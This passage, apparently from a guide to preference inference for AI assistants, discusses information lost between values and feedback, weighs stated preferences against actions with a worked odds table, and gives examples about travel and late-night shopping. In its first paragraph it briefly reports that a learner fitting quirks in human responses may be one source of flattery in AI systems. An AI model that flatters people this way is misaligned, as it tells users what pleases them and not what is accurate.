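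A harder problem is that people may not be able to say what they want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as passing through two stages, from values to judgments and from judgments to the signals that an observer sees. Each stage can lose information, and nothing later can restore it. Suppose a person has one of eight equally likely objectives but can put only four different feelings into words. An assistant that relies on their answers can identify the objective at most half the time, even if it asks a thousand times. The paper proves a general bound of this kind, which doesn't fall with more data. It also warns that once a powerful learner has extracted all the real information, it will start fitting quirks in how people respond, which may be one source of flattery in AI systems.

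Rewording the question may help a person who knows what they want but can't describe it, because they may recognise it in an example. It won't help if the person hasn't worked out what they think. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes values as highly sensitive to context and hard to express. It adds that dealing with an AI system may draw people away from their own ideals. An answer given in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another, so the assistant should ask again when the setting changes.

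### Weigh an answer against an action

When a person says one thing and does another, the assistant can treat both as evidence about which of two objectives the person has. For the statement and the action separately, it should estimate how many times more likely the person would be to say or do that under one objective than under the other. It then multiplies the two ratios.

Suppose the two objectives start out equally likely. The person says they have the first, and such answers are right nine times in ten, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the first. They then act in a way that is three times as likely under the second objective.

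| Evidence | Odds for the first objective | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| The answer and one contrary action | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| The answer and two contrary actions | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The answer and three contrary actions | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

The last rows hold only if each action is a fresh decision. Someone who set a default months ago and hasn't looked at it since has acted once, however many times the program has recorded the result, so the belief should stay at 0.75. Repeated answers may not be fresh decisions either, because people like to be consistent.

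Whether words or actions deserve more weight depends on the case. If everyone would say that their request is urgent, saying so is no evidence of urgency (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the assistant should look at who is willing to stay by the phone all evening. If only the train was running, taking it doesn't show whether the traveller prefers trains to planes, so the traveller's word is better evidence. As with the choice between readings, the ratios should come from cases in which the true objective later became known.

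Sometimes the conflict means that the assistant's list of objectives is too short. Suppose a traveller says they prefer trains but has flown on four of their last five trips. Perhaps they wanted to sound green, or perhaps the trains were full. They may also prefer trains when they have time and planes when they don't. In that case, both the answer and the actions reflected their preferences, but neither "prefers trains" nor "prefers planes" is the right objective. The assistant can check whether the flights were all on busy days, or it can mention the flights and ask which to book this time. Under the rule for asking, it should ask if the answer would change the booking enough to justify the interruption.

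More evidence won't settle every case. Someone might ask an assistant to stop them from shopping late at night, then tell it at midnight to place an order. The order may be a lapse, or the earlier request may have been just a good intention. Both explanations fit the evidence, and choosing between them requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about actions alone. The person can supply that assumption better than a designer can, if the assistant asks in advance which instruction to follow when the two conflict.
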